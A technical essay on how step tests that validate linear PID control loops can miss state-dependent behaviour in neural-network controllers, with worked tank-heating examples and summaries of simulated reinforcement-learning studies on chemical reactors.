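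Engineers call this integrator windup. Calerga's *PID Windup* explains that saturation breaks the feedback loop because further changes in the controller's output no longer affect the plant. Meanwhile, the integral keeps growing. Many controllers stop adding up errors while the actuator is at its limit, which prevents most of the excess heating. But even at full power from the first minute, the water cannot reach 80 °C before minute 10, so the response to a large step still has a different shape from the response to a small one.

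Many plants use a valve where the tank has an electric heater, and valves can stick. *Modelling valve stiction* (Choudhury, Thornhill and Shah, 2005) describes how static friction holds a valve still while the controller's command changes, until the valve jumps to a new position and then moves smoothly. In the paper's power plant records, one valve never reached its commanded position. In a refinery loop, the flow stayed constant while the command changed, then jumped.

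Suppose a steam valve heats the tank and ignores any change in its command below 5 percentage points. Under the original controller, a setpoint rise of 5 °C moves the command by 12.5 points at once, and the water starts to warm. A rise of 1 °C moves it by only 2.5 points, and nothing happens for ten minutes, until the accumulated error adds the other 2.5. A tester who tried only the larger step would miss this delay. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 1992 estimate that valve problems make about 30 percent of control loops oscillate, which suggests that such problems were common in plants full of linear controllers. Retuning does not cure the oscillation. According to *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, almost all tuning devices respond to oscillation caused by friction by lowering the controller's gain, which only makes the oscillation slower.

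A plant's gain is the change in its output per unit change in input, and in some plants it depends heavily on the operating point. Neutralizing acidic waste water is the standard example. The pH scale is logarithmic, so each unit means a tenfold change in acidity. In a strong acid with nothing else dissolved in it, moving from pH 2 to pH 3 takes about 9,000 times as much reagent as moving from pH 6 to pH 7. A dose that barely changes the pH of strongly acidic water therefore sends the pH of nearly neutral water far past its setpoint.

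In *What Are the Benefits of Linear Reagent Demand Control in Managing pH?*, McMillan puts the theoretical variation in gain at seven orders of magnitude, which carbon dioxide absorbed from the air reduces to three. The pH can also respond much faster than the concentrations in the vessel, with a time constant of 0.04 minutes compared with 20. Few fixed controllers could tolerate such changes. A textbook loop in *PID Control* (2020) works at controller gains of 1, 2 and 5, with increasing oscillation, and becomes unstable at 8. Under purely proportional control, only the product of the controller's gain and the plant's gain matters, so an eightfold rise in the plant's gain would make the loop unstable even at a controller gain of 1.

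Reactors can fail more abruptly. In *Linear Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Eker and Nikolaou simulated fixed linear controllers on several chemical reactors. In one system of two reactors in series, the controlled concentration followed a temporary setpoint rise of 80 percent almost exactly as a linear loop would. With a rise of 100 percent, it followed the linear prediction for a while, then diverged far from it. In another reactor, a setpoint step of 5.5 K first moved the temperature the right way, but then the reaction largely died out. The reactor settled near 373 K, more than 160 K colder and close to the temperature of its feed. Their analysis had put the limit on the step at about 5.45 K. Smaller steps would have given no obvious warning that a step half a degree larger could make the reaction die out.

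The same simulations support the usual practice. The two-reactor system was clearly nonlinear without a controller, but a fast linear controller made the closed loop almost linear over a large range. Strong feedback can hide much of a plant's nonlinearity, but how much depends on the plant and the tuning. When Eker and Nikolaou slowed the controller, the largest departure from the linear response grew in one reactor and shrank in others.

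A linear loop can change over time as valves wear, heat-transfer surfaces foul, and deposits alter sensors. It may obey superposition on any given day and still respond differently next year, which breaks time invariance. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a faster change in waste water, whose buffer capacity (its ability to absorb acid or base without much change in pH) varies over time and is typically unknown. Retuning also changes the loop, so if an engineer adjusts even one gain after the acceptance test, the loop in use is no longer the one that passed.

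### Gain scheduling

When a plant changes in a predictable way, control engineers traditionally use gain scheduling, in which the controller's gains vary with a measured quantity, the scheduling variable, that tracks those changes. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* describes the procedure: the engineer chooses the variable, divides its range into a few operating conditions, tunes the controller in each one and stores the gains in a table. Gain scheduling was first used on aircraft, with gains that depend on speed and altitude. In process plants, the production rate is often a good scheduling variable.

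The tank shows why. So far the inflow has replaced a tenth of the contents every minute. If it replaces a different share, f, the equation becomes

T(k+1) = T(k) + f × (20 − T(k)) + 0.08 × u(k)

Flow multiplies temperature here, so its effect does not add to the other effects. The tank is linear at any fixed flow, but each flow gives a different linear plant. For each flow, the table gives the result of a step from 40 to 45 °C under the original gains of 2.5 and 0.25, and the accumulated-error gain that would work better.

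| Contents replaced per minute | Overshoot | Settling time (2%) | Scheduled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 33 min | 0.125 |
| 10% | none | 18 min | 0.25 |
| 20% | none | 54 min | 0.5 |

With the scheduled gains, all three setpoint responses follow the same curve, with no overshoot and a settling time of 18 minutes. The load responses still differ because they depend on the tank's own speed of response, which varies with the flow.

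Bernhardsson and Åström's *Gain Scheduling* describes a loop with a strongly nonlinear valve that was either too slow or unstable with fixed gains. They tested the gain-scheduled loop by raising the setpoint from 0.2 to 0.3, from 1.0 to 1.1 and from 5.0 to 5.1. In a linear loop one of these equal steps would be enough, but here each checks a different part of the valve's curve, and a schedule with more entries would need more steps. They also warn that a schedule can fail when the scheduling variable changes quickly.

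McMillan's remedy for pH is to convert the measurement instead of adjusting the controller's gains. The plant's laboratory measures a titration curve, which relates pH to the amount of reagent, with at least 20 points in the operating range. The control system uses the curve to translate each pH reading into a percentage of reagent demand, and an ordinary PID controller acts on that nearly linear quantity. The method depends on an accurate curve, and McMillan's *pH Modeling and Control* lists contaminated samples and changes in sample temperature or composition among the causes of misleading ones.

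### What fixed gains settle and what they leave open

A controller with fixed gains reacts to one degree of error in the same way at every temperature. The loop's behavior can still depend on its state through the plant, the actuator and the sensor. A nonlinear controller can also make the loop more linear. McMillan's conversion, for example, applies a nonlinear function to the measurement to compensate for the plant's nonlinearity.

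Good practice already allows for this. In the interview with McMillan, the predictive-control specialist Mark Darby recommends testing near the expected limits of operation as well as at the nominal point, and the Grid Code's tests are likewise run at several loads. Bernhardsson and Åström advise engineers to start by sweeping the input slowly up and down, which shows how the plant's gain varies and whether the rising and falling curves differ. An engineer could reasonably conclude that testing a neural policy requires more tests like these but no new principle.

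That conclusion doesn't account for how engineers choose the test points. With a fixed linear controller, the variation comes from the physical equipment, so engineers can use physics to decide where to test, such as near full heater power, at a different flow, or on the steep part of a titration curve. They can find many of these places by sweeping the plant with the controller off. A learned policy adds a second source of variation, its weights, which need not follow the physics. Its response to one degree of error could double between 70 and 72 °C, where nothing about the water or the heater changes, and no measurement of the tank would give an engineer a reason to test at 71 °C.

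## How a neural policy makes the response depend on the operating point

A learned policy can react differently at 71 °C than at 69 °C only if it is nonlinear. Most neural networks are nonlinear, but some are exactly linear, and the standard industrial controller can be written as a linear network.

### A PID controller is a linear network

Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, show that a PID controller running on a computer is exactly a small recurrent network, one that carries a memory from each sample to the next. The memory holds two numbers, the running sum of past errors and the previous error. At each sample, the network multiplies these two numbers and the present error each by its own weight and adds the products. The three weights correspond one-to-one with the three PID gains. The tank's controller has weights of 0.25 on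 the running sum, 0 on the previous error and 2.5 on the present error, and it adds a constant 50 percent of heater power. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues call this representation classical and do not claim it as new.

This network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so we can learn as much about it from a step test as we can about the PID controller. Other networks lose this property because each unit applies an activation function, which is a fixed nonlinear function, to its weighted sum of inputs before passing on the result. Without activation functions, even a network with a hundred layers would reduce to a single straight-line formula.

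### How a ReLU network changes its gains

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a popular activation function that outputs the larger of zero and its input. A unit with a positive weighted sum is on and outputs that sum unchanged, while one with a negative sum is off and outputs zero.

For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, every unit is either zero or a plain weighted sum, so the whole network is one straight-line formula. For a network with two hidden layers, inputs x, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and constants b₁, b₂ and b₃, the action is

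u = W x + b

W = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

b = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ b₁ + W₃ D₂ b₂ + b₃

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. W and b change whenever a unit switches on or off, even though the weights stay the same. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for any number of layers.

A linear region is a part of the input space in which the network follows a single straight-line formula. At the boundary between two regions, the slopes jump but the action does not, because a unit outputs zero at the moment it switches. The heater's power would therefore not change suddenly as the water temperature crossed a boundary, but the heater would react differently to the next degree.

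Ordinary control loops already contain this kind of switching. If a controller outputs u percent and the heater can deliver only 0 to 100 percent, the delivered power is max(0, u) − max(0, u − 100), the difference between two ReLU units. A PID controller with a limited heater is therefore also a ReLU network, with zero gain beyond either limit.

Each entry of W is a local gain, which is how much the action changes per small change in a measurement at a given state. A PID controller's local gains are the same at every state. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses a neural policy's local gains in place of a linear controller's gain matrix when it linearizes the loop around a steady state.

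The plant in the small loop is y(k+1) = 0.8 × y(k) + 0.2 × u(k). If the heater setting falls by K degrees for each degree that the water warms, a small deviation from the setpoint is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.2K at each sample. Deviations die out if K lies between −1 and 9. The original controller has K = 2, which gives the familiar factor of 0.4.

### Two units added to the small loop

Suppose that training has produced the original controller plus two ReLU units:

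u = r + 2 × (r − y) + 7.5 × [max(0, r − 70) − max(0, y − 70)]

When the water is at its setpoint, the terms in square brackets cancel and the heater setting equals r, exactly what is needed to stay there. The policy therefore has a steady state with no remaining error at every setpoint. Ignoring actuator limits for now, the two units give four on/off patterns:

| Setpoint r | Temperature y | Heater setting | Next temperature |
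|---|---|---|---|
| up to 70 | up to 70 | 3r − 2y | 0.4y + 0.6r |
| above 70 | above 70 | 10.5r − 9.5y | −1.1y + 2.1r |
| above 70 | up to 70 | 10.5r − 2y − 525 | 0.4y + 2.1r − 105 |
| up to 70 | above 70 | 3r − 9.5y + 525 | −1.1y + 0.6r + 105 |

When the setpoint and temperature are both at or below 70 °C, the loop is identical to the linear one, so every step in this range has exactly the same factor of 0.4.

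More elaborate setpoint tests in this range would not help because, as in the linear loop, the temperature cannot pass 70 °C unless a setpoint does. A tester could apply random setpoints between 40 and 70 °C for a year, satisfy the persistent excitation condition many times over, and correctly predict every further record in that range without either added unit ever switching on.

A load disturbance might switch on one of the policy's hidden units. For example, if the loop is at rest at 68 °C and a burst of hot water raises the tank to 73 °C, the next reading is 65.5 °C, whereas the linear loop would give 70 °C.

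Above 70 °C, K is 9.5, which exceeds the limit of 9, and the factor is −1.1, so every deviation changes sign and grows by 10% at each sample. The policy cannot keep the water at 75 °C because the slightest disturbance would start an oscillation. Suppose an operator instead sets the heater by hand to hold 75 °C, then switches on the policy with a setpoint of 80 °C.

| Sample | 60 to 65 °C | 75 to 80 °C | 75 to 80 °C if superposition held |
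|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 85.5 | 78 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 73.95 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 64.68 | 86.66 | 79.68 |
| 4 | 64.87 | 72.68 | 79.87 |

The swings grow until sample 8, when the water falls to 69.3 °C and the temperature's unit switches off. In that region the factor is 0.4 again, which stops the growth. The loop settles into a permanent cycle between about 68.5 and 90.4 °C. These two temperatures follow from the table of patterns, because with a setpoint of 80 °C

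high = 0.4 × low + 63

low = 168 − 1.1 × high

The cycle is stable because each full round multiplies a small departure from it by 0.4 × (−1.1) = −0.44. After a small disturbance, the loop returns to the cycle instead of settling at the setpoint.

This kind of change is called a border-collision bifurcation. It happens when a steady state crosses the boundary between two linear pieces and the system's long-term behaviour changes at once. *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (2019) studies these bifurcations and applies the results to recurrent ReLU networks. In the small loop, the width of the cycle is about 2.2 times the setpoint's distance above 70 °C. A tester who stopped at 70.5 °C would see a swing of 1.1 °C and might attribute it to thermometer error, but at 80 °C the swing is almost 22 °C.

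A step test at 80 °C would reveal the cycle, but the perfect results below 70 °C give no reason to run one.

### The same setpoint from two directions

Even a test that ends at a setpoint below 70 °C can give a different result if it starts above 70 °C. The table compares two tests that end at 69 °C.

| Sample | From 60 °C | From 79 °C | From 79 °C if superposition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 73 |
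| 2 | 67.56 | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 68.42 | 67.48 | 69.64 |
| 4 | 68.77 | 68.39 | 69.26 |

The water approaches 69 °C smoothly from below, but on a 10 °C step down from 79 °C it overshoots by 9.5 °C, because at 79 °C the heater setting reacts to the temperature with a gain of 9.5. After one sample the water is below 70 °C and the unit is off, so the water then rises smoothly to 69 °C. The loop is stable at 69 °C, and an engineer who linearized it there would find nothing wrong, but the linear model describes the descent only after the first sample.

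Steps that start at 70 °C show how easily a check for linearity can mislead. The table gives temperatures as differences from 70 °C.

| New setpoint | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +10.5 | −1.05 | +10.08 |
| 80 | +21 | −2.1 | +20.16 |
| 65 | −3 | −4.2 | −4.68 |
| 60 | −6 | −8.4 | −9.36 |

Doubling the size of a step exactly doubles the response, whether the step is up or down. A tester who compared two step sizes in only one direction would conclude that the loop was linear, but a step in the opposite direction would reveal the error.

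In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) study a linear plant with one state, controlled by a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units that have no bias terms. They prove that the policy reduces to two gains, one for positive states and one for negative states, however many units the network has.

The same paper also shows that training can make the two gains equal, so that a ReLU policy ends up linear. For a quadratic penalty on state and action, the best policy is linear. If training starts from a controller that already stabilizes the plant, and the network is wide enough and the training steps small enough, both gains converge to the optimal one with high probability. The proof assumes exact gradients and a plant with a single state, so it offers little assurance for a refinery unit.

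### Which properties fail

In the small loop with two added units, each comparison below would succeed in a linear loop.

| Comparison | Result | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| A 5 °C rise from 60 °C and from 75 °C | Smooth approach; growing oscillation | Additivity, because a constant 15 °C added to the setpoint and temperature changes more than the offset |
| Rises of 5 °C and 20 °C from 60 °C | First-sample changes of 3 °C and 27 °C, not 3 °C and 12 °C | Homogeneity |
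| A rise and a fall of 5 °C from 70 °C | First-sample changes of +10.5 °C and −3 °C, which do not cancel | Additivity, and homogeneity for negative multiples |
| Approaches to 69 °C from 60 °C and from 79 °C | Smooth approach; overshoot of 9.5 °C | Homogeneity for negative multiples, and additivity through the shifted starting point |
| The same test on two different days | Identical records | None |

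The identical records in the last row are evidence about noise and wear, but not about other operating points. A tester may still take them as grounds for greater confidence, because the policy's weights are fixed and the loop is therefore time-invariant.

### What heater limits hide

The cycle between 68.5 and 90.4 °C needs heater settings of about 178 and −19, and no heater can deliver a negative setting. Limiting the setting to between 0 and 100 makes the oscillation smaller but does not stop it. Starting at 74 °C with a setpoint of 80 °C, the loop settles into a cycle between about 77.7 and 82.1 °C. The heater cannot reheat the water fast enough to sustain a larger cycle.

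Limits can also make an unstable loop pass its test. Starting from 75 °C, the policy computes a setting of 127.5, which is limited to 100. The next temperature is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100 = 80 °C, so the water reaches its setpoint in one sample without overshoot. In an exact calculation it would stay there, but a deviation of 0.1 °C would grow into full-size swings after about 32 samples. A tester who used a coarse thermometer and a short observation period could record an ideal response from a loop that cannot hold its setpoint.

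### Smooth activations

Many policies use smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, so their gains change gradually with the operating point instead of jumping at boundaries. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) points out that networks with common activations are nearly linear over a small enough range. But a smooth network is not exactly linear in any region, and there is no boundary where a test stops being representative.

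The example changes little if a smooth curve replaces each ReLU corner. With the function ln(1 + eᶻ) in place of max(0, z), K varies with temperature as follows:

| Temperature | 65 °C | 68 °C | 70 °C | 72 °C | 75 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.05 | 2.89 | 5.75 | 8.61 | 9.45 |

The loop becomes unstable at setpoints above about 72.6 °C. In a step from 60 to 65 °C, the first reading differs from the linear loop's by only 0.01 °C. With the smooth network, the gain already rises at setpoints below the unstable range, so a tester could in principle notice the change beforehand, but only by working close to 70 °C or measuring extremely precisely.

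In *Optimisation of Structured Neural Controller Based on Continuous-Time Policy Gradient*, Cho and Shin (2022) built a policy with deliberately smooth gains for a simulated missile's autopilot. A tanh network with ten hidden units sets three gains according to the angle of attack, the Mach number and the altitude. They trained it on all 108 combinations of four altitudes, three speeds and nine acceleration commands. The trained policy gave similar responses across a range of starting conditions and commands, although its gains kept changing during the manoeuvres.

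The network compensates for changes in speed and altitude, much as a gain schedule does. Cho and Shin consider the smooth gains an advantage over the usual lookup tables, which need further processing after the engineer tunes each point. They also limited each gain to a fixed range that keeps its sign correct and avoids excessive values. Even so, networks with a large hidden layer easily overfit and produced gains close to those limits.

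Gains can also change within a single test. In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026), a network sets PID gains, as in Brandner and Lucia's hybrid design, and updates them at every time step. The gains at the start of a turn may differ from those at the end, so one recorded response can reflect many different gains.

### Policies with memory

A policy with memory can react differently to the same temperature and setpoint, because its local gains may also depend on what happened earlier. In the tank's original controller, for example, the running sum of errors is zero at 60 °C with inlet water at 20 °C. A step to 65 °C raises the sum to 25, which gives the extra 6.25 percent of heater power needed.

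Suppose a learned version adds a ReLU unit that switches on when the sum exceeds 30. The unit stays off throughout this test. In winter, with inlet water at 15 °C, the sum is already 25 when the tank is steady at 60 °C. The same setpoint step then takes the sum past 30 and changes the controller's gain on accumulated error. The policy does not measure the inlet temperature, but its response depends on it through the sum. To reproduce a result, a tester would have to match the load as well as the setpoint.

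Common recurrent networks raise a second difficulty. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network keeps the memory values it passes to its output between −1 and 1. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues prove that such an output has a fixed limit, so the network cannot reproduce a PID controller's accumulated-error term indefinitely. If a one-degree error persists, the PID output keeps growing, while the LSTM output stays within its limit. An LSTM can learn to imitate the accumulation over the periods it was trained on, so a short test is a poor guide to whether the loop will remove a lasting error under a larger load. A real heater also has limits, so the difference matters only if the LSTM reaches its limit before the heater does.

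### Learned policies with linear feedback

Engineers can train a neural policy and still restrict how its gains vary. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, do this for simulated human figures and a four-legged robot with an arm. Their network takes only the reference motion (the sequence of poses the figure should follow) as input and computes a table of feedback gains from it. The action is a linear function of the figure's actual state, so at any moment of a given motion, doubling a deviation doubles the correction.

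Even with this restriction, the policies learned walking, running and a backflip about as well as ordinary networks did, and sometimes better. Xie and colleagues also penalized large local gains during training, because an oversensitive policy turns small changes in its measurements into jitter. This penalty made each training round about 1.5 times slower with an ordinary network, but added almost no time with the linear design, since that network computes the gains anyway.

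A comparable tank policy would let its gains depend on the setpoint but not on the temperature. Superposition would then hold at each fixed setpoint, as long as the heater stayed within its limits. One load test at a setpoint of 65 °C would therefore predict the response to every other size of that load at 65 °C, but not at 75 °C, where the gains could be different.

### Why engineers want gains that change

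A policy may be right to vary its gains with the state, because the best controller for a linear plant with limits on its actuators or temperatures is usually nonlinear. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) starts from this fact. With a quadratic penalty and linear constraints, model predictive control is piecewise affine, meaning that it applies a different straight-line formula in each of a finite number of regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the prediction horizon, the number of inputs and the number of constraints.

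*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that a finite ReLU network can exactly reproduce any continuous piecewise-affine policy with finitely many regions. It also points out that a linear controller, even with a memory of any finite size, must choose its first action as a straight-line function of the first measurement, so it cannot react gently to small errors and strongly to large ones.

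Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2020), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees*, train a network for this task without a predictive controller to imitate. They simulate a linear plant together with the network and adjust the weights to reduce tracking errors and constraint violations. The loop becomes x(k+1) = A x(k) + B π(x(k)), where π is the policy and the matrices A and B describe the plant. Inside a linear region with local gains W and constant b, this is

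x(k+1) = (A + B W) x(k) + B b

The plant's matrices are the same in every region, so all the variation in this loop comes from the policy.

How much the nonlinearity improves performance depends on the plant. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues added a trainable network to a heavily tuned PID controller and tested the combination in simulation on three families of plants. It lowered a long-run cost by 3.5 percent in two families and 1.9 percent in the third, though some of that probably came from further tuning of the PID part. When they started from generic PID gains instead, the combination did not reach their target of a 5 percent improvement over the tuned PID in any family. For plants like these, an engineer could reasonably forgo a few percent improvement to keep superposition. The improvement may be much larger where constraints or strong plant nonlinearity dominate.

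### How many regions trained policies cross

The running example has two switching units, while practical policies have dozens to thousands. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, over four billion for 32 units, although most of them cannot occur for any input. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, explain that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but that networks with randomly chosen weights typically have far fewer.

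In an early study, *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the regions that trained policies cross. They trained policies on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, using 18 network sizes, from 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then drew straight lines between successive states of a simulated body and calculated the exact points where units switched, so they could not miss a narrow region on the path.

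Cohan and colleagues found that, along the path of the finished policy, the number of crossings between regions rose by only about 50 percent during training. They had expected training to concentrate small regions where the policy spends its time, since smaller regions allow finer control. The finished policy's path had about as many crossings per unit of length as paths made by random actions. This density depended mainly on the number of units, and deeper networks had only slightly more crossings than shallow ones of the same size. The researchers concluded that policies become skilled mostly by adjusting the formulas in existing regions, with only moderate growth in complexity.

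The number of crossings varied with the training method. A second reinforcement learning algorithm began with many more crossings but later followed a similar pattern. Networks trained to imitate finished policies had far fewer crossings and showed no general increase. This is a useful hint for process control, because many learned process controllers imitate predictive control. However, all the imitation runs used a single walking task, and the networks also started from different weights.

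These counts do not measure how much the gains change at each boundary. A gain may change by only a thousandth, or it may jump from 2 to 9.5, as in the small loop. That loop becomes unstable with only two switching boundaries, while a policy with hundreds could be nearly linear. A moderate number of regions is therefore weak evidence that the result of a step test holds at other operating points.

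Later work has come closer to measuring the changes themselves. Patel and Montúfar prove that, up to constants, the density of boundaries near a network's data limits how much its output can vary there. This limit is an average over the data, so if a tank policy's data came almost entirely from 40 to 70 °C, it would barely reflect what happens at 75 °C. Patel and Montúfar also reproduce an earlier observation that the number of regions near the training data falls sharply late in training, unlike the moderate rise that Cohan and colleagues saw in policies.

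Wei and colleagues list the regions within a bounded set of inputs, such as an operating envelope, by working through the network layer by layer. Their method solves small optimization problems to find which units can switch inside each region, then moves to the neighbouring regions until none remain. Because it covers the whole set, it finds small regions that random sampling can miss. For the small loop with setpoints and temperatures between 40 and 80 °C, it would return the four patterns in the table above, including the one with a gain of 9.5, without a physical test.

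## What happened when learned process controllers left their training conditions

Listing a network's linear regions shows where its gains change, but experiments can show whether the plant reaches those regions and how the loop behaves there, which the list can't. Engineers have run these experiments mostly in simulation, and the failures they recorded came from the plant and the simulator as well as the policy.

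### A reactor below its lowest trained setpoint

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, simulates a stirred reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, and B into a by-product C. The controller adjusts the inflow and the temperature of the cooling jacket to hold the concentration of B and the liquid volume at their setpoints.

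The study compared three controllers. The first was a pure neural policy, with three layers of 128 units, that computed both actions directly from recent measurements and setpoints. In the second, a smaller network with three layers of 16 ReLU units set the gains of two PID controllers at every time step. The third was a pair of PID controllers with fixed gains, which an optimizer had tuned on the setpoints used to train the networks. The nine training setpoints ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 mol/m³ of B, with 0.75 appearing twice.

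The test setpoints were 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75, in that order. Only the first was outside the trained range, and the last had been used in training. The plant stayed the same. The reward was the negative of a weighted sum of squared setpoint errors and control effort, so values closer to zero are better. The pure policy scored −2.08, the gain-setting network −1.33 and the fixed PID −1.77.

Bloor and colleagues report that the pure policy tracked poorly at a setpoint of 0.075. The policy is the likely cause, since the fixed PID did better on the same plant. Unlike the PID, the pure policy had no accumulated-error term, so at a new setpoint it had to extrapolate from the jacket temperatures that had worked at other setpoints.

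The size of this effect is uncertain. Each reward covers the whole schedule, so it doesn't show how much the policy lost at 0.075 alone, and the study gives no matching score for a schedule entirely inside the trained range. The study repeated the training with ten random seeds but gives only one test reward per controller. Bloor and colleagues describe the gain-setting network's advantage over the fixed PID as marginal and suggest that it may partly reflect how the PID was tuned.

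A second test changed the feed instead of the setpoint. The networks were trained on sudden rises in the feed's concentration of A to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 mol/m³, then tested on a rise to 1.75. They received no measurement of this concentration. The gain-setting network scored −1.38 and the pure policy −1.76. The pure policy missed its setpoint both before and after the disturbance, even though 1.75 lies between values it had trained on.

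### The same reactor near its maximum

The next schedule raised the setpoint from 0.45 to 0.88, close to the highest concentration of B that the reactor can reach. A warmer jacket produces more B up to a point, but above about 390 K the second reaction speeds up and consumes B, so the plant's gain falls and can change sign. A controller that heats the reactor when B is short can then make the shortage worse.

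With its original controller, the small loop from the earlier sections multiplies any deviation by 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 at each sample. If the heater's effect reversed, the factor would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and every deviation would grow by 20 percent per sample. Only a controller gain of the opposite sign could restore the factor of 0.4.

On this schedule, the fixed PID (reward −6.81) and the gain-setting network (reward −4.04) both became unstable. The PID's gains were constant, so the plant must have caused the difference between stable operation at 0.45 and instability near 0.88. Using a linear controller did not prevent the instability, because the loop as a whole was nonlinear.

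The gain-setting network failed for a related reason. Its limits allowed proportional gains from −5 to 25, but it had never trained in a region where a small or negative gain was useful, so its gain stayed large and positive. After Bloor and colleagues retrained it on setpoints that included the maximum, it lowered the gain, the loop stabilized and the reward rose to −2.07. This result shows the value of wider training but is not evidence of generalization, because 0.88 was by then within the trained range.

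### Start-ups and grade changes learned from logs

Many plants have no simulator good enough for training, but they have years of operating logs. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on these logs without testing its actions on the plant. Start-ups and grade changes (switches from one product specification to another) are good candidates because operators repeat them and the logs show many ways of doing them.

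Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulated a reactor that makes a polymer and releases heat as it does so. At about 365 K, the reaction can run away, with heat speeding up the reaction and the reaction producing more heat. They logged 100 runs of each of three transitions, under PI controllers (PID without the rate-of-change term) with randomly chosen gains:

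- a start-up to 100 kg/m³ of polymer at 350 K
- a downward grade change, from there to 90 kg/m³ at 355 K
- an upward grade change, which reverses the downward one.

Of the two learning methods, behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions, and implicit Q-learning gives more weight to actions that led to higher rewards. Each policy ran 100 times on each transition. The table scales rewards so that, for each transition, the worst logged run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

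| Controller | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged PI controllers, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |

The simulated plant and the transitions were the same as in the logs, so new conditions cannot explain the score of 4.7. The policy failed because its training method copied the slow controllers that were common in the log, which made it slow to bring the polymer concentration back to its setpoint. Implicit Q-learning produced a good policy from the same kind of data.

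The weak policy's worst case would have been hard to predict. Durkin and colleagues' description of the plant calls the upward change comparatively simple, because the reactor cools and a runaway is less likely, but in their results it was the most difficult of the three. An engineer who used the physics to decide where to test most thoroughly would probably have chosen one of the other two.

The correction in the third row uses a second network, which estimates the cost of each possible action and shifts the policy's choice toward one with a lower estimated cost. The network's structure guarantees that the estimated cost has only one minimum. This restriction made it worse at predicting logged costs, explaining 73 percent of their variance compared with 99 percent for an ordinary network. Yet it reduced the actual cost more consistently in simulated upward changes, so accuracy on logged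 data was a poor guide to which network would control the reactor better.

Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, reported a clearer success with a different design. At every step, their controller searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, after subtracting a penalty for state-action combinations unlike those in the logs, instead of storing a fixed action for each state. In 100 simulated start-ups of a similar reactor, its reward averaged 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the logged runs. On a simulated paper machine switching from 64 to 102 g/m² paper, it improved control of ash and moisture but slightly worsened control of the paper's weight. The tests used the same operating envelope, spread of starting conditions and measurement noise as the logs, so both results describe performance inside the logged conditions.

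As a step toward using learned controllers on real plants, Durkin and colleagues propose shadow trials, in which the existing controller runs the plant while engineers record what the learned one would have done. Engineers could spot strange outputs this way at low risk, but they would not see the states the plant would reach if the learned controller were running it.

### Leaving the data in an unchanged plant

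*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) analyses what happens when a trained network replaces the controller that collected the training data. The replacement changes which states the loop visits, even if nothing else changes. If the original controller keeps the loop stable, the paper predicts that this shift will be limited and roughly proportional to the error in the network's weights. It also points out that logs from a well-regulated plant may lack persistent excitation because the plant hardly moves.

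Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, measured how often a learned controller goes outside its training data. They returned to the start-up problem from *HOFLON* and kept the plant and starting state fixed. They varied the critic (the learned model that predicts an action's reward) and the strength of the penalty for unfamiliar actions. They ran each version 15 times, using five separately trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise.

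A step counted as outside the data if it was unusually far from its ten nearest logged records. A run counted as a failure if its total reward was below 6,000, as it was in 4 of the 100 logged PI runs. Each critic was either a large set of decision trees or a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. With the Gaussian process, the penalty was based on that uncertainty.

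| Critic and penalty | Failed runs | Steps outside the data in the first 20 hours (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 45% |
| Decision trees, original penalty | 0 of 15 | 35% |
| Gaussian process, no penalty | 13 of 15 | 80% |
| Gaussian process, strong penalty | 0 of 15 | 7.5% |

When the Gaussian process had no penalty, the controller typically raised the coolant to its limit of 400 K after about ten hours, although the coolant had stayed between 340 and 345 K in every logged run. The critic had no data at 400 K, so it returned a default value, the average reward in its training data. The search selected that action, and the failure was severe because this reactor is capable of thermal runaway. It ran away and reached 553 to 568 K, compared with a peak of about 360 K in the hottest logged run.

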